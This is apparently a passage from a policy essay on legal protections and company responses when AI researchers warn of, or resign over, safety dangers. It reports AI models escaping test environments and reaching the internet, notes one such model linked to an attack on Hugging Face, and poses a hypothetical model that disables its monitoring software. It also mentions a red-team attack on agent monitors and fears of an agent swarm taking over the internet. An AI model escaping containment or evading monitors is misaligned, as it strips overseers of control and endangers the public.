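They would also protect some public disclosures, under conditions similar to Europe's. They describe direct public disclosure as unprecedented in US law, but Chambers had spoken to a newspaper. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court also ruled for an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to cut security on flights. Both were federal employees, so the proposal would extend to private AI companies a rule that already applies to parts of the government.

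### The bill in Congress

S.1792 went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman to back the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office. The House has a companion bill, H.R. 3460.

The sponsors then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons submitted amendment 6115 on 24 June 2026. The Congressional Record (2026) lists it among more than 200 amendments from that day, as "ordered to lie on the table". This means senators can bring it up later, but many amendments never get that far. Sayidali and colleagues call its protections nearly identical to those of S.1792 and say it improves on the bill by covering contractors, but S.1792 already covers independent contractors.

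Legal 500 reports that Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September. This procedure avoids a long debate but lets any lawmaker block a bill (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*). The attempt evidently failed, because the bill was still pending on 5 November. It is unclear who objected or why.

S.1792 does not appear to have become law as of the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes lawmakers still arguing over what to add to the defence bill, with most of the attention on chip exports to China. If neither the bill nor the amendment passes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again in the next one.

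### The Great American AI Act and its successors

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a much larger proposal that also contains whistleblower protections, the 269-page draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The draft puts these protections in the same subtitle as its rules on transparency and independent verification. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, undergo two outside audits a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

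Sayidali and colleagues find that this draft has, "to an extent", much the same strengths as Grassley's proposals, including a reasonable-belief standard, protection for both internal and external reports, and a ban on forced arbitration. They still consider S.1792 the strongest proposal because it protects reports of danger as well as reports of illegality. They are not neutral, since they helped write the analysis that recommends amendments to S.1792, but protection for reports of danger would matter a lot to a researcher whose employer is obeying the law.

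According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the draft was split into 11 bills, and its safety provisions went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. The Act would require developers of frontier models to plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. If both bills became law, these duties would make S.1792 more useful, because S.1792 protects reports of any breach of federal law connected with AI. An employee who saw her company hide an incident could then report a violation without having to argue that the danger was substantial and specific.

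The June draft would also have overridden, for three years, state laws on how developers build AI models. According to Trahan's office, federal rules would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. SB 53's whistleblower rules might have been overridden along with the rest of the statute, while general employment laws were more likely to survive. Lau and colleagues wrote on 1 December that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, and might go ahead without Obernolte. That version would be safer for Californian whistleblowers if the federal protections are at least as good as the ones they replace.

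### Should the law protect warnings about lawful dangers?

LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, considers S.1792's cover for lawful dangers its most important feature. The argument for such cover has five premises:

1. Some of the gravest dangers from AI come from conduct that no law forbids.
2. Staff often learn about these dangers before outsiders do.
3. Public authorities could do something useful with the information.
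4. Fear of reprisal stops some staff from passing it on.
5. Legal protection would reduce that fear, at a cost smaller than the harm it prevents.

Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who realises, before the Hugging Face attack, that an OpenAI model could break out of its test environment. If she warns a government agency, it might be able to prevent the attack, but it is unclear whether current US law protects her, because she may not be able to name a law that the company is breaking.

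The second premise is generally true, although Anthropic's staff missed the January 2026 break-in for months. The third is less obvious because an agency can't fine a company for something legal, but governments have other powers. Lau and colleagues report that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models from public access, then lifted the controls by the end of the month. Whether or not that was wise, officials can act on a danger without first finding a violation, and they will do it better with accurate information.

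The 1981 survey of federal employees gives some support to the fourth premise, since many respondents cared about protection from retaliation. But more of them cared whether a report would have any effect, so protection alone may not persuade many people to come forward if nobody acts on their reports.

Most objections concern the fifth premise. One is that "danger" is too vague, because nearly every new model carries some risk and a company can't tell in advance which complaints the law will protect. The *Chambers* factors remove much of this vagueness by excluding remote and speculative harms. Congress has also protected workers in hazardous industries for decades, and Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* gives nuclear energy and airlines as examples. Courts will find the factors harder to apply to AI, though. They can compare a shortage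 of park police with accident figures, but they have no such record for a model that might escape control.

Companies also worry about their trade secrets. S.1792 covers only disclosures to officials, members of Congress or people inside the company, so a worker could not use it to justify giving a model's design to a competitor. However, the bill protects only a "lawful act", and the federal immunity for revealing trade secrets applies only to someone who suspects a violation of law. A researcher who reports a danger that breaks no law and includes secret design details might have neither protection. The obvious solution is for Congress to extend the immunity to confidential reports of danger. Until then, she would be safer reporting the test result without the design.

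A third objection is that people will abuse the law. An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could report a danger he doesn't believe in and then call the dismissal retaliation. The requirement of a reasonable belief makes this harder, and a company with good records can show that it would have dismissed him anyway, though it would still have to pay lawyers to do so. The 90-day presumption that Gitau and colleagues propose would increase that cost, because each such case would start with a presumption against the company. The risk of abuse is a fair reason to hesitate over the presumption, but a weak reason to deny protection to employees who report honestly.

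On balance, the argument works for specific information given to someone with public responsibilities. A company loses little if an official learns that its test environment leaks, and the public may gain a lot. The argument is much weaker for general forecasts, which authorities can already get from researchers outside the company.

### A pretraining researcher's post

A hypothetical researcher, much like Jacob Coxon, works on pretraining and believes that her company's future models could kill everyone by 2030. She says so on X without revealing any document or incident, and the company fires her the next day.

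| Law | Is she covered? | Is the forecast? | Is the post? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not | Doubtful | No |
| EU directive | Yes, if she works in the EU | Only if it points to a breach | Only under the three conditions |
| British law | Yes, if she works in Britain | Possibly | Only under strict conditions |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Yes, if the company is listed | No | No |
| Dodd-Frank | Only if she also reports to the SEC | No | No |
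| New York and Illinois statutes | Yes, in those states | Doubtful | No |
| S.1792 | Yes | Doubtful | No |

The forecast easily exceeds SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths, but it describes what the whole industry may do over several years and does not identify a specific danger in her employer's present activities. A judge who applied the *Chambers* factors would find the harm as severe as possible, but would probably call it speculative.

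Sending the same forecast to a senator would fix the problem with the recipient but not the problem with the content. If she instead told the senator that her company's newest model had disabled its monitoring software in three test runs, and that managers planned to release it next week anyway, S.1792 would very probably protect her. SB 53 still might not, because she works in pretraining. Coxon had moved to safety research a week before he left Anthropic, so he may briefly have been a covered employee, depending on his duties.

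For an appearance like his before the New York City Council, protection also depends on which recipients the law covers. New York's section 740 counts elected local bodies as public bodies, so it could protect someone employed in that state who tells the council about a specific danger. S.1792 lists members of Congress as recipients but not city councillors.

None of this affected Coxon, because he resigned and Anthropic is not known to have punished him for the posts. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang lost their jobs. S.1792 might cover dangers they raised with senior colleagues, but it would not cover anything they told METR, which is neither a public agency nor part of OpenAI.

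### What a stock-market listing changes

Sarbanes-Oxley mainly protects staff of companies with publicly registered shares. Alphabet's employees have had this protection for years, and Anthropic's gained it when the company listed in November 2026, two months after Coxon left. OpenAI's staff will mostly lack it until the company lists, although the act sometimes covers employees of a listed company's contractors.

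The report must still concern fraud or a breach of the SEC's rules. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* makes the same point about companies with AI products. A listing helps a safety researcher because the company must then keep describing its business and risks to investors, and she can compare those public statements with what she knows. For example, if an annual report states that the company has had no serious loss of control over its models, a researcher who has read an internal report of such an incident can tell her supervisor or the SEC that the statement may be fraudulent.

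An employee can use securities law to expose a danger that her company has hidden from investors. If the company has told them that its products might cause a catastrophe, it has not deceived them about that risk, so she has less to report and cannot use securities law to object to the risk itself.

A stock market listing changes Dodd-Frank's coverage less than Sarbanes-Oxley's, because Dodd-Frank already covers securities fraud at private companies. The Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that Dodd-Frank protects workers from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. It does not protect a worker who tells only her manager, although she may have a claim under Sarbanes-Oxley once the company is listed. Dodd-Frank's financial awards to whistleblowers depend on the SEC imposing large penalties, which is more likely when a company has misled thousands of public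 investors.

### Equity lost by resigning

Anti-retaliation laws compensate people for what an employer does to them. If a researcher chooses to leave, her unvested shares lapse under the ordinary terms of her grant, so she has no retaliatory act to complain about, even if she left for admirable reasons and had earlier made a protected report.

The main exception is constructive dismissal, where the law treats a resignation as if the employer had fired the person. In *Turner v. Anheuser-Busch* (1994), the Supreme Court of California held that the employer must have created or knowingly allowed conditions so intolerable that a reasonable person would have felt compelled to resign. A researcher might meet this test if the company responded to her safety report by removing her projects, cutting her pay and encouraging colleagues to harass her, but moral discomfort with the company's lawful plans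 would not be enough. Coxon described colleagues who were frightened but free to talk, which falls far short of the standard.

A researcher who is fired illegally may still not recover all her shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported pay data from Anthropic engineers, with a median of about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. S.1792 would award double back pay but does not specify whether that includes equity, and courts have often treated the value of lost shares as speculative. In *Shah v. Skillz*, a California court held that stock options are not wages.

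Suppose the invented researcher with the $4.8 million grant also earns $25,000 a month. The company fires her at month 7 for a protected report, and she wins her case two years later, having found no other work. She has lost $3 million, made up of $600,000 in salary and $2.4 million in shares at their original value. If back pay means salary alone, doubling it gives her $1.2 million, less than half of her loss, unless the court also awards damages for the shares. If back pay includes the shares, she gets $6 million.

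Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity explicitly. They also suggest accelerated vesting, in which a successful whistleblower would receive future instalments of shares early. That could make reporting much less frightening for someone with most of a large grant unvested. But she would qualify only if she made a report and suffered retaliation for it, so a researcher who resigned in protest without reporting anything would still receive nothing.

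## Effects inside the companies

A researcher who resigns in protest has no claim under US law to the shares she loses, so the most she can hope for is that the company changes. Companies often change something after a prominent departure, and the researcher's admirers tend to credit her for it, though some of those changes would have happened anyway.

### When a departure deserves the credit

It is reasonable to credit a departure with a change if four conditions hold:

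1. The change came after the departure.
2. It answers the complaint that the person made.
3. The company had not already planned it.
4. No other cause explains it better.

Few changes can be clearly attributed to a resignation. If a company planned a reform for the spring but announces it in the autumn, two days after a resignation, the resignation may have affected only the timing. One event can also cause both the departure and the change, as when an accident frightens a researcher into leaving and her managers into tightening the rules. Looking for changes that follow a resignation also misses some real effects, such as when a manager drops a plan for fear of losing staff and never announces it.

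A departure can influence managers in several ways, including by making them fear losing other staff and recruits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he has used this fear to influence competitors. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This account makes Anthropic look good, and thezvi suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think it will help them get the job. But if recruits can have this effect, someone who resigns from a competitor and explains why presumably can too.

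Public embarrassment gets a faster response from companies. Sam Altman apologised for OpenAI's exit terms the day after Piper's first article about them. But embarrassment also fades quickly, and a well-worded statement may be enough to end it.

Information can also reach the board, though current employees are better placed to deliver it. Material from Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, helped persuade the directors to dismiss Altman in November 2023. While working at OpenAI, Mikita Balesni discussed his proposal on monitorable models with a board member. After the company dismissed him, he and his two colleagues had to make their case to the board in an open letter.

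Finally, a departure can embolden colleagues who stay. The evidence for this is more people objecting under their own names.

### OpenAI's concessions in 2024

OpenAI's retreat from its exit terms comes closest to passing the test. It followed about a month after Daniel Kokotajlo left without signing them, and it addressed the complaint almost exactly. OpenAI said it had noticed the provision about a month before the story broke, but its representatives were still using it as a threat that spring, so the company probably had no firm plan to drop it.

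Press coverage could also explain the change, but that coverage depended on former employees who refused to sign or whose documents reached a reporter. The refusals and documents therefore mattered more than the resignations. The resignations still helped, because Sutskever and Jan Leike had announced theirs that same week, which gave reporters a reason to ask why people who left OpenAI said so little.

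On 28 May 2024, eleven days after Leike wrote that safety had taken second place to products, OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee. Altman was one of the four directors who led it, so he helped oversee his own decisions. He left the committee in September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with any safety concerns.

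This partly answers Leike, who had also complained that his team struggled to get computing power. The board had other reasons to act. It was rebuilding itself after the crisis of November 2023, and it announced in the same statement that OpenAI had begun training its next frontier model. The resignations may well have led the board to form the committee sooner, but they probably did little more.

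OpenAI may have had several reasons to publish its policy on raising concerns in the autumn of 2024. By then it had faced the *Right to Warn* letter, the complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission and Senator Grassley's questions. OpenAI had said in July that it already had a whistleblower policy, so the main change was that outsiders could read it. The policy meets only some of the letter's requests, since even the 2026 version doesn't protect reports to an independent body such as METR. Former staff probably deserve some credit because they helped start the pressure, but by the time of publication OpenAI had more to fear from a regulator and a senator than from them.

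### Safety teams that closed

But OpenAI also disbanded two teams when their leaders left. In July 2023 it had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling superhuman AI. It dissolved the team in May 2024, days after its leaders, Sutskever and Leike, resigned, and moved the remaining members to other groups. It broke up Miles Brundage's AGI Readiness team when he left in October 2024.

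The leaders' departures may not have caused their teams to close. Leike said that his team had been short of support for months, and when a company stops valuing a team, that can lead both the leader to quit and the company to close the team. OpenAI also closed a third group, its Mission Alignment team, in February 2026, even though the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, stayed at the company as chief futurist.

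The departures probably made the closures easier. Someone who leads a team can object to closing it, and managers may not want to provoke a public resignation. Once the leader has gone, neither obstacle remains. A departure may therefore affect when a team closes, even if the team would have closed anyway.

### The weeks after Jacob Coxon left

Coxon clearly prompted Evan Hubinger's reply, which Hubinger posted the next day, naming Coxon and agreeing with him. Stanciuc quotes Hubinger as saying that Anthropic is "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence. Hubinger had already argued publicly in 2025 that alignment was an unsolved problem, but this time he had a far larger audience. Anthropic isn't known to have punished him, which may have shown colleagues that they could be equally frank about the danger, though frankness alone doesn't change how the company trains its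 models.

Amodei's response is much harder to attribute. On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay arguing that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up. He proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the access of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits to the pace of progress, which would require the US government to exempt them from antitrust law.
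3. Democracies negotiate limits with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its competitors did. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this step lets other people check what Anthropic does but doesn't slow the company down, and that every step that would slow it down depends on somebody else.

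The order of events fits the idea that Coxon caused this, though the content fits it less well. Amodei agreed with Coxon about the pace, but the only thing Anthropic promised to deliver alone was evaluators, which Coxon had not asked for. The evaluators do partly address his objection that private companies are deciding on such a gamble among themselves.

Much of the essay repeated earlier proposals. In June, the chief executive's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei) had called for a faster political response to AI. The Decoder reports that he wanted mandatory testing by qualified third parties in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his proposal, a government agency could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. That same month, Anthropic called for an option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to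 the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. The promise to bring in permanent evaluators was new, but a company would probably need more than four days to settle such a commitment.

The July attack on Hugging Face explains Amodei's essay better than Coxon's resignation does. Infobae notes that Amodei never mentions Coxon, and that he attributes his change of mind to the attack and to how fast AI had been advancing since the summer, partly because models were helping to build their successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

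The companies' actions before 8 September support this explanation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, dated 20 July 2026, said that a model trained for long tasks had failed in ways the company's tests had missed, and that the company had suspended internal access and designed new tests and monitoring. PBS reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some evaluations that summer while they added safeguards. OpenAI later disclosed that models had reached the public internet during tests by an outside firm, Irregular, because of a misconfigured test environment. Incidents were therefore already changing both companies' practices without a prominent resignation.

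The attack also helps explain the resignation. Coxon told The Wall Street Journal, in the article that Hindustan Times reprinted, that METR's report on the attack had shocked him, and he left days after reading it. If the same report influenced both Coxon and Amodei, anyone who simply compares events before and after the resignation will credit Coxon with changes that the attack caused.

That still leaves Coxon some influence over when Amodei published the essay and how it was received. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, argues that Amodei could expect a good hearing because of what others had already done, and lists the resignation first among the events that made the timing right. A dated draft would be better evidence of Coxon's influence. If Amodei had written most of the essay by August, Coxon can have affected little except the publication date.

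Altman's pledge was more immediately a move to match a competitor than a response to the resignation or the attack. Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace* reports that he endorsed Amodei's essay and wrote that giving independent evaluators employee-like access was a great idea and "we will do the same". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Elon Musk, who posted "Dario is right", endorsed the whole plan.

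### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators can only judge what a company lets them see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that these evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time, which can make their work less rigorous. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

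Both companies had worked with outsiders before September. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described an existing programme of third-party assessments, and *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026), published the following May, gave advice on designing them. METR lists a three-week exercise, published in March 2026, in which one of its staff attacked Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

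The terms of four arrangements with METR and one with Apollo Research, another evaluator, show what changed. METR (2025) and METR (2026) describe the earliest two. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the summer pilot at OpenAI, CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* covers the October agreement, and thezvi reproduces Apollo's terms.

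| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR, October 2025 | Unredacted drafts of a report on sabotage by models, plus further evidence in writing and conversation | METR published a review and commented on the redactions |
| OpenAI and METR, June 2026 | Remote use of GPT-5.6 Sol, including its raw reasoning | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post |
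| OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, 21 July to 11 August 2026 | One researcher from each organisation, accompanied on site, with internal code, documents and some staff | A broad summary of a 61-page report; OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions on their own |
| Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | Six people with office space, company hardware and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk teams, except to model architecture, customer data and legally privileged material | No veto for Anthropic; narrow redactions that METR can question in public |
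| OpenAI and Apollo, November 2026 | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and records, and approved staff | OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable |

In OpenAI's summer pilot, outside researchers were already working inside the company, with access to its code, seven weeks before Coxon resigned, so his resignation cannot have given OpenAI the idea.

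Anthropic's October agreement keeps most of what Amodei promised, and the freedom to publish without the company's approval is a large improvement on the terms METR had accepted at OpenAI in June. Even this improvement may not be due to Coxon alone. CNA, which carried the Reuters report, says that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic had recently become more open in the negotiations. METR published its own proposed terms the day before the agreement. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, however, and evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need its approval before they publish.

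OpenAI's agreements of 16 November fall well short of Altman's pledge. METR will study misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward. Transluce gets six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models used only internally. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers look inside models during training. thezvi notes that none of the four organisations has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

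The assessors' access to employees is the weakest part of the arrangement. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's Slack. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say that OpenAI refused to confirm a statement, which is a useful safeguard but is unlikely to reassure a nervous employee.

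OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. This is a fair reply to the complaint that these are short pilots, but it doesn't explain why Altman offered employee-like access two months earlier. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack got two days on site, later extended to six, so four months is still a real advance.

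ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's announcement linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment that six technology companies had signed. The accord, the attack and Anthropic's example all encouraged such agreements, so Coxon's resignation adds very little to the explanation for them.

### Promises and enforceable changes

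Companies answer departures mostly with undertakings about the future, and these differ in how far anyone else can check or enforce them.

| Undertaking | Who can check it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's release of former staff from non-disparagement terms, 2024 | The people who received the emails | A court, if it treats the emails as binding |
| Anthropic's commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short | Anyone who compares versions of its policy | Nobody; Anthropic withdrew it |
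| Altman's pledge of employee-like access | Anyone who reads the November terms | Nobody |
| METR's access at Anthropic | METR, which can publish what it finds | METR can walk out and say why, but it has no known power to compel access |
| OpenAI's agreements with two states on its restructuring, 2025 | Mainly the two attorneys general | The attorneys general of California and Delaware |

Anthropic's withdrawal of a core safety commitment shows how little such a promise may be worth. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* reported that the company had removed the commitment early in 2026. It did so in late February, about two weeks after Mrinank Sharma published his letter about pressure to set values aside. His departure may have influenced the decision, but it did not prevent it.

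The agreements with the two states are of a different kind because OpenAI needed the attorneys general to accept its conversion into a public benefit corporation. They obtained 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the original plan, says the most important one requires directors to consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security. Former employees had campaigned on the issue, but the attorneys general had the power to refuse the conversion.

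Companies could make their promises firmer by writing them into their published safety frameworks, which California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow. If Anthropic wrote METR's access into its framework, the state could penalise it for breaking the commitment. Anthropic could still amend the framework, but it would have to publish and justify the change.

### Staying and organising

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies have signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories, who include Jasmine Wang, want an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research can keep up. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* covered the letter in the same issue as the escapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so the letter was already circulating in the summer.

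The letter meets the attribution test better than Coxon's resignation does. It came before Amodei's essay, had nearly the same title, asked for much the same thing and gave much the same reason. The Hugging Face attack is a strong alternative explanation for why he wrote the essay, but it can't explain his wording. People who stayed in their jobs seem to have supplied the idea that their chief executives adopted in September. Coxon brought the idea to a much larger audience, so the letter and the resignation probably reinforced each other.

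More than 250 Google employees backed Alex Turner's petition, but Google signed the Pentagon contract anyway. It is not known to have changed any of the contract's terms since Turner resigned.

Google had given way in similar circumstances in 2018. Thousands of its employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out work on weapons. The staff revolt explains this far better than any other cause. Far more people took part than in 2026, some of them left during the campaign, and the contract was worth little to a company of Google's size. But Google dropped the ban on weapons work in 2025.

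### Does pressure from staff work?

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast on careers that do good, argues that pressure from staff can change how AI companies behave. He says many people at these companies want to do the right thing, and managers fear that staff will decide they are working for the bad guys. That reputation would make it harder for a company to keep and hire the people it needs. He thinks such pressure has achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort behind it, and will matter more as AI advances too quickly for governments to respond in time. He wants staff to object loudly and sometimes to quit and speak in public.

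His main example is a federal bill that Anthropic drafted and circulated privately. It would have let the government halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded a court in Washington that catastrophe was imminent, and each order would have expired after 45 days. The bill would also have overridden most state laws on frontier AI. After heavy criticism online, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about state laws, and thezvi reports that Amodei opposes broad federal override in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Wiblin considers the concession too small and asks Anthropic's staff to keep pushing. The episode is good evidence that criticism can change a company's position, although much of the criticism came from outsiders and nobody had to resign.

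Staff pressure seems to have achieved more when companies had little to lose by giving in. OpenAI lost almost nothing by giving up a clause it had hardly enforced, and a company risks little by publishing a policy. Pressure has achieved far less on decisions that could lose a company its place in the race, such as slowing the development of a model or turning away the Pentagon in 2026. It also works only on companies whose employees care. Turner asked NDTV how quickly a company that saw no need to slow down would replace OpenAI and Anthropic if both stopped.

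The case against leaving starts from Hirschman's point that easy exit can weaken voice. Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 would object to a hasty release. Fifty of the objectors resign, and the company replaces them with recruits who are as likely to object as the original 1,000 were. Ten of the recruits would object, so the number of objectors falls to 160. To make up the loss, the resignations must win over 40 of the people who stayed, or 0.8 for each person who left. In general, each departure must win over 1 − *r* colleagues, where *r* is the share of recruits who would object. If publicity about the resignations deters cautious applicants, *r* falls and each departure must win over more colleagues, but never more than one.

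A resignation as widely read as Coxon's could easily meet that requirement, while a quiet one almost certainly won't. But a newly persuaded engineer can't replace a team leader who knows which tests the company skipped and can refuse to approve a launch. After Leike resigned, OpenAI no longer had a team dedicated to the Superalignment team's job, whatever sympathy his resignation won him.

Opponents of leaving also argue that public exits lead managers to tell their staff less. The events of 2026 give this only limited support. Five weeks after Coxon left, Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had ever had. Where companies did restrict access, they were worried about secrets. The Straits Times reports that they fear evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals, and OpenAI wrote its restrictive November terms after its October dismissals over alleged mishandling of information.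 A researcher who resigns without revealing secrets gives managers much less reason to restrict access than a suspected leak does.

Whether to leave therefore depends heavily on the job. Zvi Mowshowitz opposes working at AI companies except in some safety roles, according to the notes to 80,000 Hours' *Bonus*. Coxon had barely started in safety research, so Anthropic's safety work lost very little when he left. If someone in Tomek Korbak's position as METR's contact inside OpenAI resigns, the evaluators lose an ally who knows what to ask for, and the company chooses the replacement.

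## Effects on lawmakers, regulators, courts and the public

Legislatures, regulators and courts can force a company to make changes that its staff can only press for. A researcher who leaves may therefore achieve more by influencing these institutions than by persuading former managers. Too few researchers have left AI companies to show how often this works, but economists have studied whistleblowers in other industries in some detail.

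### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied who first brings large corporate frauds to light. They started with 2,171 US shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004, kept only those against domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets, and dropped suits that courts had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. After a few further exclusions, 216 cases remained. For each case, they searched about 800 news articles to find out who had first exposed the alleged fraud. The frauds are alleged because the companies generally settled without admitting anything.

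Employees exposed 17 per cent of the frauds revealed by someone other than the company itself. Industry regulators and the media each exposed 13 per cent, auditors 10 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent. Employees probably exposed more because they come across the evidence in their ordinary work, whereas SEC officials have to look for it.

The best-known whistleblower in a scandal is not always the person who first exposed the wrongdoing. Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal with exposing the energy company Enron, rather than Sherron Watkins, the insider whom the press called the Enron whistleblower. They think people like her can speed up a scandal that is already under way.

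The study includes 27 employee whistleblowers. The 2009 manuscript gives two figures for the share who hid their identity, 45 per cent and 37 per cent. The lower figure is probably right, because the other percentages fit a group of 17 named employees. Of those 17, 14 (82 per cent) said they had lost their job, quit under duress or seen their duties change significantly. By contrast, none of the study's 17 journalists who exposed a fraud was demoted in the following year, compared with 12 per cent of colleagues in similar posts.

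Money seems to make a large difference to whether employees expose fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who reveals a fraud against the government can collect 15 to 30 per cent of the money the government recovers, and the successful claimants in the study received $46.7 million on average. In healthcare, where the government is a major customer, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. The difference remained after adjustment for regulation and for how hierarchical companies in each industry are, and frivolous suits were no more common in healthcare than elsewhere.

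The study found no such effect from legal protection. The employees' share fell from 18 to 13 per cent after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave whistleblowers at listed companies new rights in 2002. The later period was short, so this is weak evidence that protection fails. It should still concern supporters of S.1792, the Senate's AI whistleblower bill, which offers protection but no reward.

### What happens to the companies

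A complaint can also change how a company behaves. Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, used complaints of retaliation that employees had made to a federal labour agency. According to Newswise, the study compared 317 large listed companies that faced such complaints between 2003 and 2010 with similar companies that had faced none. The accused companies misreported their finances less and avoided tax less aggressively for at least two years after the year of the complaint.

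Wilde's explanation is that managers expect the SEC to look at them more closely once someone has come forward. That is plausible, but a company with unusually aggressive accounting may both attract complaints and have more room to improve. Comparing it with similar companies reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Call, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, found that whistleblower involvement was associated with higher fines, longer prison sentences for executives and a quicker start to proceedings. A summary of an earlier version, Call, Martin and colleagues (2015), *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, covers 1,133 enforcement actions between 1978 and 2012, of which 145 involved a whistleblower. Controlling for the seriousness of the offence and the size of the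 company, penalties against companies in those 145 cases were about $77 million higher on average and prison sentences were nearly 22 months longer.

These averages are sensitive to extreme cases. A single $5 billion penalty would add about $34 million to the average of 145 cases. Kuvvet (2019) argues in *Are a few huge outcomes distorting financial misconduct research?* that the results depend on the 11 largest outcomes, and that nobody outside the team can check how it decided which cases had a whistleblower. Members of the team reply in *A Response to “Are a Few Huge Outcomes Distorting Financial Misconduct Research?”* that their evidence as a whole does not depend on extreme cases.

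Kuvvet's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that serious misconduct is more likely to produce both a whistleblower and a heavy fine, so the whistleblower may not be the reason the fine is heavy. The study's controls for seriousness help, but they can't capture everything that a colleague and a prosecutor would both notice. The study also leaves out tips that led to no enforcement action. Harry Markopolos, who warned the SEC five times about Bernard Madoff's fraud, says that nobody listened until it was far too late.

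### What carries over to AI

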